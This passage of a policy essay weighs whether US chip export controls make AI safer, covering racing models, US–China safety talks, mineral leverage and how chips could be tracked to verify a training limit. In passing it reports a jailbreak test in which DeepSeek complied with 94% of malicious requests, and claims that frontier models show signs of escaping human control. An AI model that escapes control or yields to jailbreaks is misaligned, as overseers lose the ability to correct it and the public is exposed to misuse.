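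Chip controls don't restrain each American company's most important competitor, which is usually another American company. Häggström describes Anthropic as racing mainly against OpenAI, and both can buy the chips that China can't. A two-year lead over China doesn't help Anthropic if it expects OpenAI to overtake it within weeks. Amodei answered in 2025 that one law could bind all the American companies, whereas no authority could bind both the United States and China. Since then California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws with Anthropic's support, but his speed limits are still only a proposal. The federal government has also been an unreliable regulator. The Commerce Department lifted its June 2026 restrictions on two Anthropic models less than three weeks after imposing them, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*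 (2026) calls the government's approach volatile.

OpenAI wants the companies to agree on limits. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) contrasts this with Amodei's essay of the same day, which focuses more on how fast AI improves than on how capable it becomes. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals. If that is true, a lead over China isn't enough to make companies careful.

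The companies have not agreed on how to measure capability. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of words or parts of words in the text, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the one that came next. If the model always gives the right word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies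 could easily game it. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Such training can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting text.

Chip controls would matter more if American companies agreed on such a limit and Chinese companies did not. With a seven-month lead, the Americans could stay at the limit for about seven months before a Chinese model passed it, and a longer lead would give them more time for safety work. But developers may not need tighter controls before accepting modest rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would not make the United States lose its lead. It describes China's strategy as "fast follow" and says China's best chance of dominating is in applications of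 AI.

### Safety practice in China and the United States

Anthropic makes a fairly strong case that Chinese developers do less testing. It reports that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers published any safety evaluations, and that none published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. It also cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often publish their models' weights, which lets users remove any safeguards.

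A difference as large as 94% to 8% is unlikely to come from bias alone, even though Anthropic competes with these companies and CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the result. But the figures mostly concern misuse and provide little evidence about whether a developer can keep control of its own systems. According to Amodei, the worst such failure happened at OpenAI, and Anthropic and other developers have had similar but less severe incidents. American companies may have more of these incidents because their models are more capable, and they may also report more of them. Either way, the leading companies have not yet shown that they can control the strongest models.

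China's government takes the dangers of AI more seriously than many supporters of chip controls assume. Belfield noted in 2024 that China already regulated generative AI, that a draft AI law singled out models trained with large amounts of compute, and that the Communist Party had committed to setting up a safety institute. In November 2026 the party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay does not require companies to test their models, and Anthropic says that growing concern among Chinese researchers has not yet brought safety practices up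 to American standards. But Chinese officials have become more willing to discuss AI safety. Amodei understood in early 2025 that they had shown little interest, and in September 2026 they agreed to a channel for talks.

If the controls exist because Chinese developers are careless, safer practice by those developers should be a reason to relax them. The present rules don't allow for this, because BIS considers where a company has its headquarters and who will use the chips. A Chinese developer that tested its models as thoroughly as Anthropic does would still need a licence that a careless American developer would not. As an alternative, Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI.

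Such an agreement would not satisfy people who worry mainly about what China's government would do with AI that works as intended. Anthropic points to facial recognition in Xinjiang and to the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. More safety testing would not prevent either. This is a strong reason to deny chips to the Chinese state, and it holds even if American developers don't use their lead carefully. But it doesn't address how the leading country would use its own power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants democracies to deny chips to their adversaries but also to ban fully autonomous weapons at home, and he doubts that either governments or companies can safely have sole charge of powerful AI.

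### What developers gain from the controls

Anthropic benefits commercially from the policy it recommends. Chinese developers sell competing models, often at lower prices. They would also buy many of the same chips, so the controls make it easier for American developers to get compute. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai examined the commercial and political interests behind Anthropic's policy proposals after the US government restricted two of the company's models in June 2026. They asked how far those restrictions exposed a gap between technology companies' safety claims and their concrete interests.

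Amodei has denied trying to "manipulate and order the chip market", according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025). He said Anthropic wanted the same restrictions at every layer of the industry, including its own. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is a real cost, but we can't infer from it how much the company gains from weaker Chinese competition. Nvidia has the opposite interest and argues that withholding chips helps Huawei.

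Amodei's proposed speed limits would also bind Anthropic, so proposing them is better evidence of concern about safety than supporting controls that bind only its competitors. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would do the company some harm even if every American rival faced it too, because customers would wait longer for better models and Chinese developers would have time to catch up.

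## The argument that chip controls make AI more dangerous

Some critics accept that chip controls slow Chinese developers but think the controls still make AI more dangerous. They argue that the controls provoke a race, use up American influence over Chinese AI, spoil safety talks, and raise the risk of sabotage or war. The arguments about influence and sabotage are hard to reconcile, because the controls use up influence only if China learns to do without American chips, but give China a motive for sabotage mainly while it still needs them.

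### Racing and cutting corners

A government that withholds chips from a rival shows that it regards AI as a contest. The rival may respond by spending more and testing less, and developers in the first country may then hurry too. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect a race to leave less time and money for safety research, make developers more secretive and tempt otherwise responsible ones to cut corners. They write about racing in general but take Washington's repeated loosening of the chip controls as a sign that it has not consistently been racing, and by the same reasoning strict controls would look like racing.

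*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing also makes an opponent more likely to race. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, no matter what the other does. On that view, provoking China has no downside, because China would race anyway.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model that helps to test the claim. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI:

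- Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$. A high $\mu$ means that skill matters more than risk-taking.
- Each team chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.
- A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster 0, and a rival's success $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ the team doesn't care who wins. At $e = 1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

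Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, which gives it a payoff of about $s - \Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it gets $s(1 - e)$. Letting the leader win is at least as good when $se \le \Delta$, so the leader can afford a safety level of

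$$s_{\text{leader}} = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

| Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |

Chip controls that doubled the gap would cut the risk from 60% to 20%. If they also doubled the enmity, the risk would return to 60%. Until the leader reaches full safety, the controls help only if they increase the gap by a larger factor than they increase the enmity. Both supporters and critics of the controls can therefore cite this model, and nobody has measured how much enmity the controls cause.

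In the model, the gap that matters is between the two best teams. In 2026 both are American, so chip controls do little to change the gap or the enmity between them. A Chinese developer would become the relevant competitor only if the American companies agreed to slow down together.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams, $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, the chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67% if every team knows them all. Adding a third team raises those figures to 67% and 75%.

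Later models complicate this. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, while firms that hold back over a long period each need to see whether the other is doing the same.

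*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers the case where the harm from losing control of AI would exceed the value of winning the race, and argues that self-interest could then lead countries to a moratorium. If so, evidence that AI is dangerous may do more to prevent a race than any change in the chip rules.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. It uses data from 338 participants who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

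Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They then looked for other patterns. The odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also took more risks, although this result was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed models. Being ahead did not make players more careful if they had just moved unsafely.

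If AI developers behave like this, controls that leave Chinese companies behind could make those companies more reckless. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, a follower that is far enough behind stops competing. But the players in the experiment risked only their own winnings, not a disaster for everyone.

The history of the controls only modestly supports the claim that they provoke a race. Four years after the first broad controls, Rendall and colleagues found that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If the controls were enough to provoke a race, it would probably have been visible by then. American leaders can also talk about a race while relaxing the controls. Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and has also approved H200 sales to China.

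### Losing influence over Chinese AI

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants Chinese developers to keep building on American chips and software. According to Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Huang points out that nearly half the world's AI developers are in China. While those developers depend on American products, Washington can attach conditions to sales and threaten to stop them, and American companies can see some of what their customers do. If the developers move to Huawei, the United States loses that leverage and visibility.

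Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks the controls on chipmaking tools do the same kind of damage. Every Chinese factory that can't buy foreign tools becomes a place for Chinese toolmakers to improve theirs. Memory factories are especially useful for this because they don't need the most advanced lithography, and the toolmakers can apply what they learn there to logic chips. The United States also made American staff leave advanced Chinese factories, so American companies now know less about what happens inside them.

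Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this argument because it has lost most of its sales in China. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it exposes a weakness. Influence over Chinese AI makes people safer only if the US government eventually uses it, for example by refusing chips to a developer that won't test its models. Each time, Nvidia would lose sales and Chinese companies would have another reason to switch to Huawei.

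The January 2026 rule on the H200 suggests what such influence could look like, since it set conditions on buyers' customers and on sharing models. Triolo thinks Beijing would be unlikely to let companies comply with some of these conditions. China then held up most of the chips, so Washington could not have gained much influence through these sales even when it allowed them.

The controls may still have made Chinese buyers harder to win back. A Chinese company would be unwise to build its business on chips that Washington has repeatedly permitted and then restricted. This has brought investment to Chinese chipmakers, but Huawei's output in 2026 is still less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, so the United States still has a lot of influence that it could lose.

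Chip controls could also make AI more dangerous by encouraging open models. Jin and colleagues suggest that developers who can't rely on foreign chips and platforms put more value on models they can run and change themselves. They compare this with Huawei's support for an open operating system after it lost access to parts of Android. They also found that the best versions adapted by other developers repeatedly matched or beat the official releases of the same size. So a model can become more capable after its maker has lost control of it, and users can remove its safeguards. But China was already promoting open development in its 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy, seven years before the first broad chip controls, so the controls can explain only part of the move toward open models.

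Triolo would move the definition of an advanced chip up to Nvidia's Rubin generation or the later Feynman generation, raise the limit for chipmaking to 3 or 2 nanometres, and drop all memory controls. This would be a poor safety policy because memory limits Huawei's output. China would get much more compute within a few years, while the United States would get influence it might never use. A narrower version that reserved the best chips for buyers who accept safety tests would at least get something in return.

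### Trust and the 2026 safety talks

Safety cooperation requires each government to tell the other about its failures and how it tests for them. A government that thinks its rival wants to hold back its economy has reason to distrust any safety proposal from that rival. Triolo believes China would be more willing to discuss AI governance if the United States narrowed its controls. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make cooperation on safety research much harder.

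The summits of 2026 are a partial test of this argument, because Washington kept its main chip controls all year and added to them in November. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and that the talks did not cover chip controls. Both governments agreed to the system within a week. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed the incident channel and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. CBS News reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

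These commitments are modest. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to report. The dialogue's name came from Trump, who prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

Before the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods for testing AI while they continued to compete (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The United States tightened its chip rules just before the leaders met. They still agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved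 in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

Chip controls evidently don't prevent safety talks, but it is less clear whether they keep the talks shallow. None of the reported agreements limits what either country's developers may build, but distrust over chips is not the only possible reason. At the September summit, Xi called for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs on AI, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). A president who doesn't want limits at home is unlikely to negotiate strict ones abroad, whatever his policy on chips.

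The November rule on rented chips may be a harder test of the argument about trust. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the rule to strain relations, and its main effects are still to come. The argument will look weak if Chinese companies lose much of their rented compute after the February 2027 deadline and officials still share testing methods. If China suspends the dialogue in protest, critics will have their first clear case of chip controls harming cooperation on AI safety.

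### Taiwan and sabotage

If China can't buy chips made in Taiwan, it has less to lose from a shutdown of Taiwan's factories. The United States would still lose a great deal, since its developers get most of their chips from TSMC. Rendall and colleagues warn more generally that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

China still depends heavily on TSMC. By ChinaTalk's estimates, about 1.9 million of the 2.8 million H100e available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025 came from foreign chips they had bought, smuggled or rented. TSMC made nearly all of these. They would keep working in a war, but China would get no more of them. The Taiwan argument therefore becomes stronger as the controls become more effective, and ending the rental of chips abroad would give China one less reason to keep TSMC open. Even so, China's claim to Taiwan is much older than AI,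 and lost chips would be a small part of the damage from a war with the United States.

The sabotage argument starts from a form of deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call mutual assured AI malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). No country would try to dominate the others through AI, because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The rivals would start with spying and cyberattacks on training runs and, in the extreme case, strike data centres. The three also recommend tracking AI chips to keep them away from terrorists, so they don't consider every chip control a provocation.

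Controls could upset this balance by leaving China with no other way to keep up. Suppose the United States has a chance $q$ of gaining a decisive lead, which would cost China a loss $L$. If sabotage works with probability $r$ and costs China $K$, including any retaliation, then it is worth attempting when

$$r \times q \times L > K$$

With invented values of $L = 100$, $r = 0.3$ and $K = 20$, sabotage isn't worthwhile at $q = 0.5$, because the left side is only 15. If controls raise $q$ to 0.8, the left side becomes 24 and China has a reason to attack. Armstrong's model doesn't capture this danger because its teams can only speed up or slow down.

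The same controls would make the United States less afraid of a Chinese lead. If China's chance of a decisive lead fell from 0.5 to 0.2 and the other values stayed the same, the left side of Washington's calculation would drop from 15 to 6. So the controls make an American attack less likely and a Chinese one more likely. China would also have a motive to attack if the American lead came entirely from money and talent. American companies would probably be ahead even without the controls, so the controls account for only part of the danger.

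Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either country would go to war over AI. Officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and striking a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely risky, especially to stop something that looks harmless. They think the danger would be greatest if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. METR has found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which makes that scenario less remote than when the US designed the controls.

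Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. Chip controls that work well would leave Chinese officials facing that choice.

### When safety policy depends on mineral supply

China's mineral controls raise a different problem, which is whether a safety policy can last. Suppose one government restricts chip exports to make AI safer, and another can cut off its rare earths. The first government will drop the restriction if it expects the cutoff to continue and the monthly harm, after using stocks and substitutes as far as possible, is greater than the monthly value it places on the restriction. In that case, the restriction lasts only as long as the mineral supplier tolerates it.

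A safety rule is at a disadvantage in this comparison because its benefit is a lower chance of an accident that may never happen, while car factories without magnets stop within weeks and their owners complain at once. A new refinery or a larger stockpile reduces $H$, so it can protect a safety policy even if nobody built it for that purpose.

To confirm the claim fully, there would have to be a case in which the United States adopted a chip rule for safety reasons, China restricted minerals in response, and the United States gave way because of it. No such case exists. The American rules that came under mineral pressure had military and commercial aims, and the results were mixed:

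| American rule | Chinese pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HBM controls, December 2024 | ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | kept |
| H20 licence requirement, April 2025 | slow rare earth licences | eased in July 2025 |
| Limits on chip design software, May 2025 | slow rare earth licences | lifted within weeks |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | new rare earth controls | suspended in November 2025 |
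| Rule on rented chips, November 2026 | threat of unspecified countermeasures | kept so far |

In 2025, China's pressure over minerals helped to reverse recent American rules, but not the main controls on AI chips, HBM and chipmaking machines. The reversals are a bad sign for any new safety rule, which would have fewer powerful supporters in Washington. Events in 2026 add little evidence, because China has not cut off any more minerals from the United States over chips.

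The United States can also drop a safety policy without pressure from China. The short-lived licence requirement for two of Anthropic's models was closer to a safety rule than anything in the table, because it concerned what the models could do. Minerals played no apparent part in the decision to lift it.

Triolo expects China's rare earth licensing to constrain American action against China for a decade. He blames the chip controls, which he thinks forced Beijing to build a serious export control system. The chip controls probably sped up that work, but China had already passed its export control law in 2020. A decade seems long for rare earths as a group, since new plants are due from 2028, though it may be about right for some heavy rare earths.

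Relaxing chip controls might not fully restore the supply of rare earths. A senior Chinese trade official said in October 2025 that China could not allow its rare earths to come back in missile guidance systems. Triolo doubts that MOFCOM will ever license magnets for American military use. If he is right, Washington could drop a chip rule and still lack the minerals its armed forces need.

Mineral dependence limits only those AI safety policies that take something away from China, such as chip controls or sanctions for breaking an AI agreement. China has no reason to cut off minerals over a California law that requires safety reports, or a federal law that makes American companies wait 90 days before using a new model for research. It might even welcome such laws, since they would slow its competitors.

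Those policies also depend on American allies, some of which are more exposed than the United States. Controls on chipmaking tools need Japan's cooperation, and Japan has lost most of its yttrium and dysprosium imports since 2024. If China offered to restore those supplies in return for Japanese etching machines, Japan would have to weigh its factories' needs against a policy designed largely by the United States. An American stockpile would help these allies only if the United States were willing to share it.

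## Using the chip supply chain to verify an AI agreement

If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of frontier models, each would worry that the other was cheating. Most proposals for verifying compliance rely on chips, because a large training run needs tens of thousands of them, inspectors can count them, and a few factories make nearly all of them.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system to prevent any training run above a set number of operations. They prefer a compute limit to safety tests because testers find only the dangers they think to look for, and because the limit takes effect before the model exists. European law already imposes extra duties on developers who train a model with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Because any fixed limit goes out of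 date as algorithms improve, Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts revise it when developers matched earlier test results with less compute.

### Chips and enriched uranium

These proposals borrow heavily from nuclear inspections. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, and weapons use about 90%. Enriching uranium to weapons grade takes thousands of centrifuges, which few companies can make. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can weigh the uranium that goes in and comes out. AI chips are also hard to make, and many steps in their production have even fewer suppliers.

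Inspectors can measure much less about chips than about nuclear material. Dust from an enrichment plant can reveal what the plant made months earlier, but a chip that trained a forbidden model looks just like one that answered customers' questions. The compute needed for a given AI ability has also been falling at least 2.5-fold a year, whereas physics fixes how much uranium a bomb needs. And although a country can hand over its uranium, inspectors can't be sure they have deleted every copy of a forbidden model. They therefore need to catch the violation during training, which may last only three months.

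### From the factory to the workload

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. A data centre may be hard to find, and developers are learning to train one model across several sites, so no single site has to look suspicious. Inspectors would first establish where the chips are, then keep monitoring them.

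A **register** would give each chip an identity when it leaves the packaging plant, then record every owner until the chip is destroyed. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms by readiness and puts a register in the near term, meaning it needs engineering but no new science. Smugglers can copy a serial number, so some researchers want to identify chips by tiny accidental differences in their circuits, but this method needs more work.

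For **tracking sales**, governments already have customs data and export licences, and cloud companies have billing records, but nobody combines these across countries. A customer can still split a large job between several cloud companies so that none of them sees all of it.

**Declaring and inspecting data centres** needs no new hardware. Owners would report their sites, and inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Ansari also considers inspections possible today, though they require a lot of staff and don't provide continuous monitoring. To find undeclared sites, governments could look for heat and heavy electricity use. Weather-forecasting computers also give off heat and use a lot of electricity, and nobody has published how often such a search would raise a false alarm.

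Checking **what the chips compute** is much harder. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a data centre records every job and inspectors rerun randomly chosen pieces to check the declared results. The inspectors then calculate whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run. The reruns must be done on computers that both governments trust with commercial and military secrets, and no such computers exist. Ansari reports that software can already recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but no one has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work.

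Meters built into the chips would help. One design uses 10,000 small security blocks of about 40,000 transistors each, for a total of 400 million, or 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. The time needed is a bigger obstacle than the space on the chip. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips have the meters. If work began in January 2027, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart think a secure processor that could be added to existing chips might take less than two years to design and test, although early versions might not withstand a determined government. Ansari argues that such devices don't have to be impossible to break into, as long as inspectors can see that someone has tried, which is also how IAEA seals work.

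Inspectors could also restrict the cables between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow ones outside it. The groups could still serve customers, because 100,000 words of text take up well under a megabyte. But they could not easily train a large model together, since the updates that chips exchange when training a trillion-parameter model come to about 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

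This method has two weaknesses. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, although Kimi K3 is 280 times that size. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating attempts at problems, which separate groups can do independently.

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least ready. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. An agreement in the next few years would therefore depend mostly on both governments letting foreign inspectors into their most valuable data centres. A limit on capability, like the one Altman and Brockman proposed, would require even more access, because inspectors would have to test the model itself and confirm that the developer had not substituted a weaker one.

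### Location checks and the bills in Congress

A chip can prove roughly where it is because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key, and the server times the reply. If the round trip takes $t$ and $c$ is the speed of light, the chip is no farther away than

$$d_{\max} = \frac{c \times t}{2}$$

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is within 600 kilometres, which is consistent with a data centre in Malaysia. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than \$1 million over several years.

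The chip's secret key is the weak point, because a smuggler who extracts it can use a cheap device in Malaysia to send replies in place of a chip in Shanghai. Smugglers can also keep the chip offline, since training doesn't need the internet. The missing replies would be a warning, but someone would still have to find the chip.

Congress may soon require such checks. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House's final version of the annual defence bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which covers chip tracking. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that Republican leaders released the text on 8 December and that the House could vote that week. The package would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips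 to China for 18 months and press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment.

The Chip Security Act does not require electronic tracking. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. "Periodic" audits at the buyer's site would count as one. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, makes the good objection that owners who know when the auditors are coming can move chips around beforehand. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, says exporters would also have to tell the department when a chip turned up in the wrong place.

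The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) called the mechanisms the bill would require "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". CCIA (a computer industry group) and other trade associations asked in a joint letter for government and industry engineers to evaluate the technology before Congress mandated it. But Nvidia, a member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, seems less doubtful in private. In an interview summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not comment.

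Other evidence supports Foster. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already run on H100s, and Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Location checks therefore look practical when chip owners cooperate, but this evidence doesn't show whether they would work against a government that wants to defeat them. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton, another sponsor, concedes that no tool is foolproof.

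The industry's claim that tracking will put customers off is stronger. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a mandate would make American chips look as if Washington controlled them. China's internet regulator had already raised this fear when it summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025. Its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. It also cited claims that Nvidia could shut chips down remotely, which the company denied. In July 2026, after the three bills entered the defence package, Beijing called the American measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

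A location check doesn't let anyone switch off a chip, but Foster plans to go further with a bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. The system would verify the licence before a chip could connect, so a Chinese buyer would have to trust Washington to keep renewing it. China might accept the same technology more readily under a treaty if a joint agency ran the servers and used them to verify American chips too.

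### How many chips could go uncounted

Suppose an agreement forbids any training run of more than $C$ operations. A cheat with hidden chips that each perform $r$ operations a second, at a fraction $u$ of full speed for a time $T$, needs

$$N = \frac{C}{r \times u \times T}$$

chips to reach the limit. The table assumes H100s running at 40% of full speed for a year. To give a sense of scale, it compares them with a world stock of 50 million H100e. ChinaTalk counted 20 million at the end of 2025, Nvidia should have added 23 million in 2026, and other designers several million more.

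| Limit (operations) | Hidden H100s needed | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ | 800 | 0.0016% |
| $10^{26}$ | 8,000 | 0.016% |
| $10^{27}$ | 80,000 | 0.16% |
| $10^{28}$ | 800,000 | 1.6% |

A limit of $10^{27}$ is about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so it would keep training at roughly the scale of recent frontier models. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had already brought chips with eight times the compute a cheat would need into China by the end of 2025. Those chips have many owners, and gathering 80,000 of them in one place would be conspicuous. If a cheat left the chips scattered and they ran at only 10% of full speed, it would need 320,000 of them, which is still less than half of the smuggled total.

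Exempting small sites would be risky for the same reason. If inspectors ignored every site with fewer than 5,000 chips, a government could in principle exceed the limit with 17 such sites running at full efficiency, or about 65 running at a quarter of that efficiency.

A developer could also cheat on declared chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If a company of that size could not account for 5% of its chip-hours over a year, the missing hours would equal 85,000 H100s running all year, again enough to pass $10^{27}$ FLOP. The records therefore have to cover more than 95% of chip-hours.

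Inspectors would find missing chips more easily if the chips were on the register. If a fraction $f$ of the registered chips has disappeared, a random check of $n$ chips finds at least one missing with probability

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 80,000 of 50 million registered chips were missing, checking about 1,900 randomly chosen chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. But if 5% of chips failed each year, owners would have 2.5 million dead chips to account for, and could claim that the missing 80,000 were among them. Inspectors would therefore have to collect the dead chips. Sampling also cannot find chips that were never registered.

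Better algorithms make verification harder. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling 2.5-fold a year, a limit of $10^{27}$ would have to drop to $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ within two years to keep the same ability out of reach. A cheater would then need fewer than 13,000 chips. Verification could plausibly support a pause of a year or two on the largest training runs, which might be long enough for some safety research, but it could not keep a dangerous ability out of reach for a decade.

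### What the export controls contribute

The chip controls have already created some of what a register needs. Licence applications to BIS name buyers, laboratories test chips bound for China, and foundries must check what their customers order. The Netherlands and Japan are used to coordinating with Washington on rules for chipmaking machines. Scher and Thiergart add that the controls concentrate compute in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part in an agreement. They also suggest that if strong controls and good security preserved the American lead, Washington could regulate frontier AI at home and might not need a treaty in the short term. A lead of a few months gives Washington little time to do this.

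But the controls also encourage China to make chips that appear in none of these records. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is 880,000 H100e, and a tenth of that would be enough to exceed a limit of $10^{27}$. A register would be of little use without inspectors at Huawei's foundry, SMIC. Inspectors would need to know SMIC's production and yields to count the chips leaving its factories, and they would probably see which foreign machines it uses. American officials would like that information to tighten the controls. China has little reason to admit inspectors unless Washington agrees not to use what they learn against SMIC.

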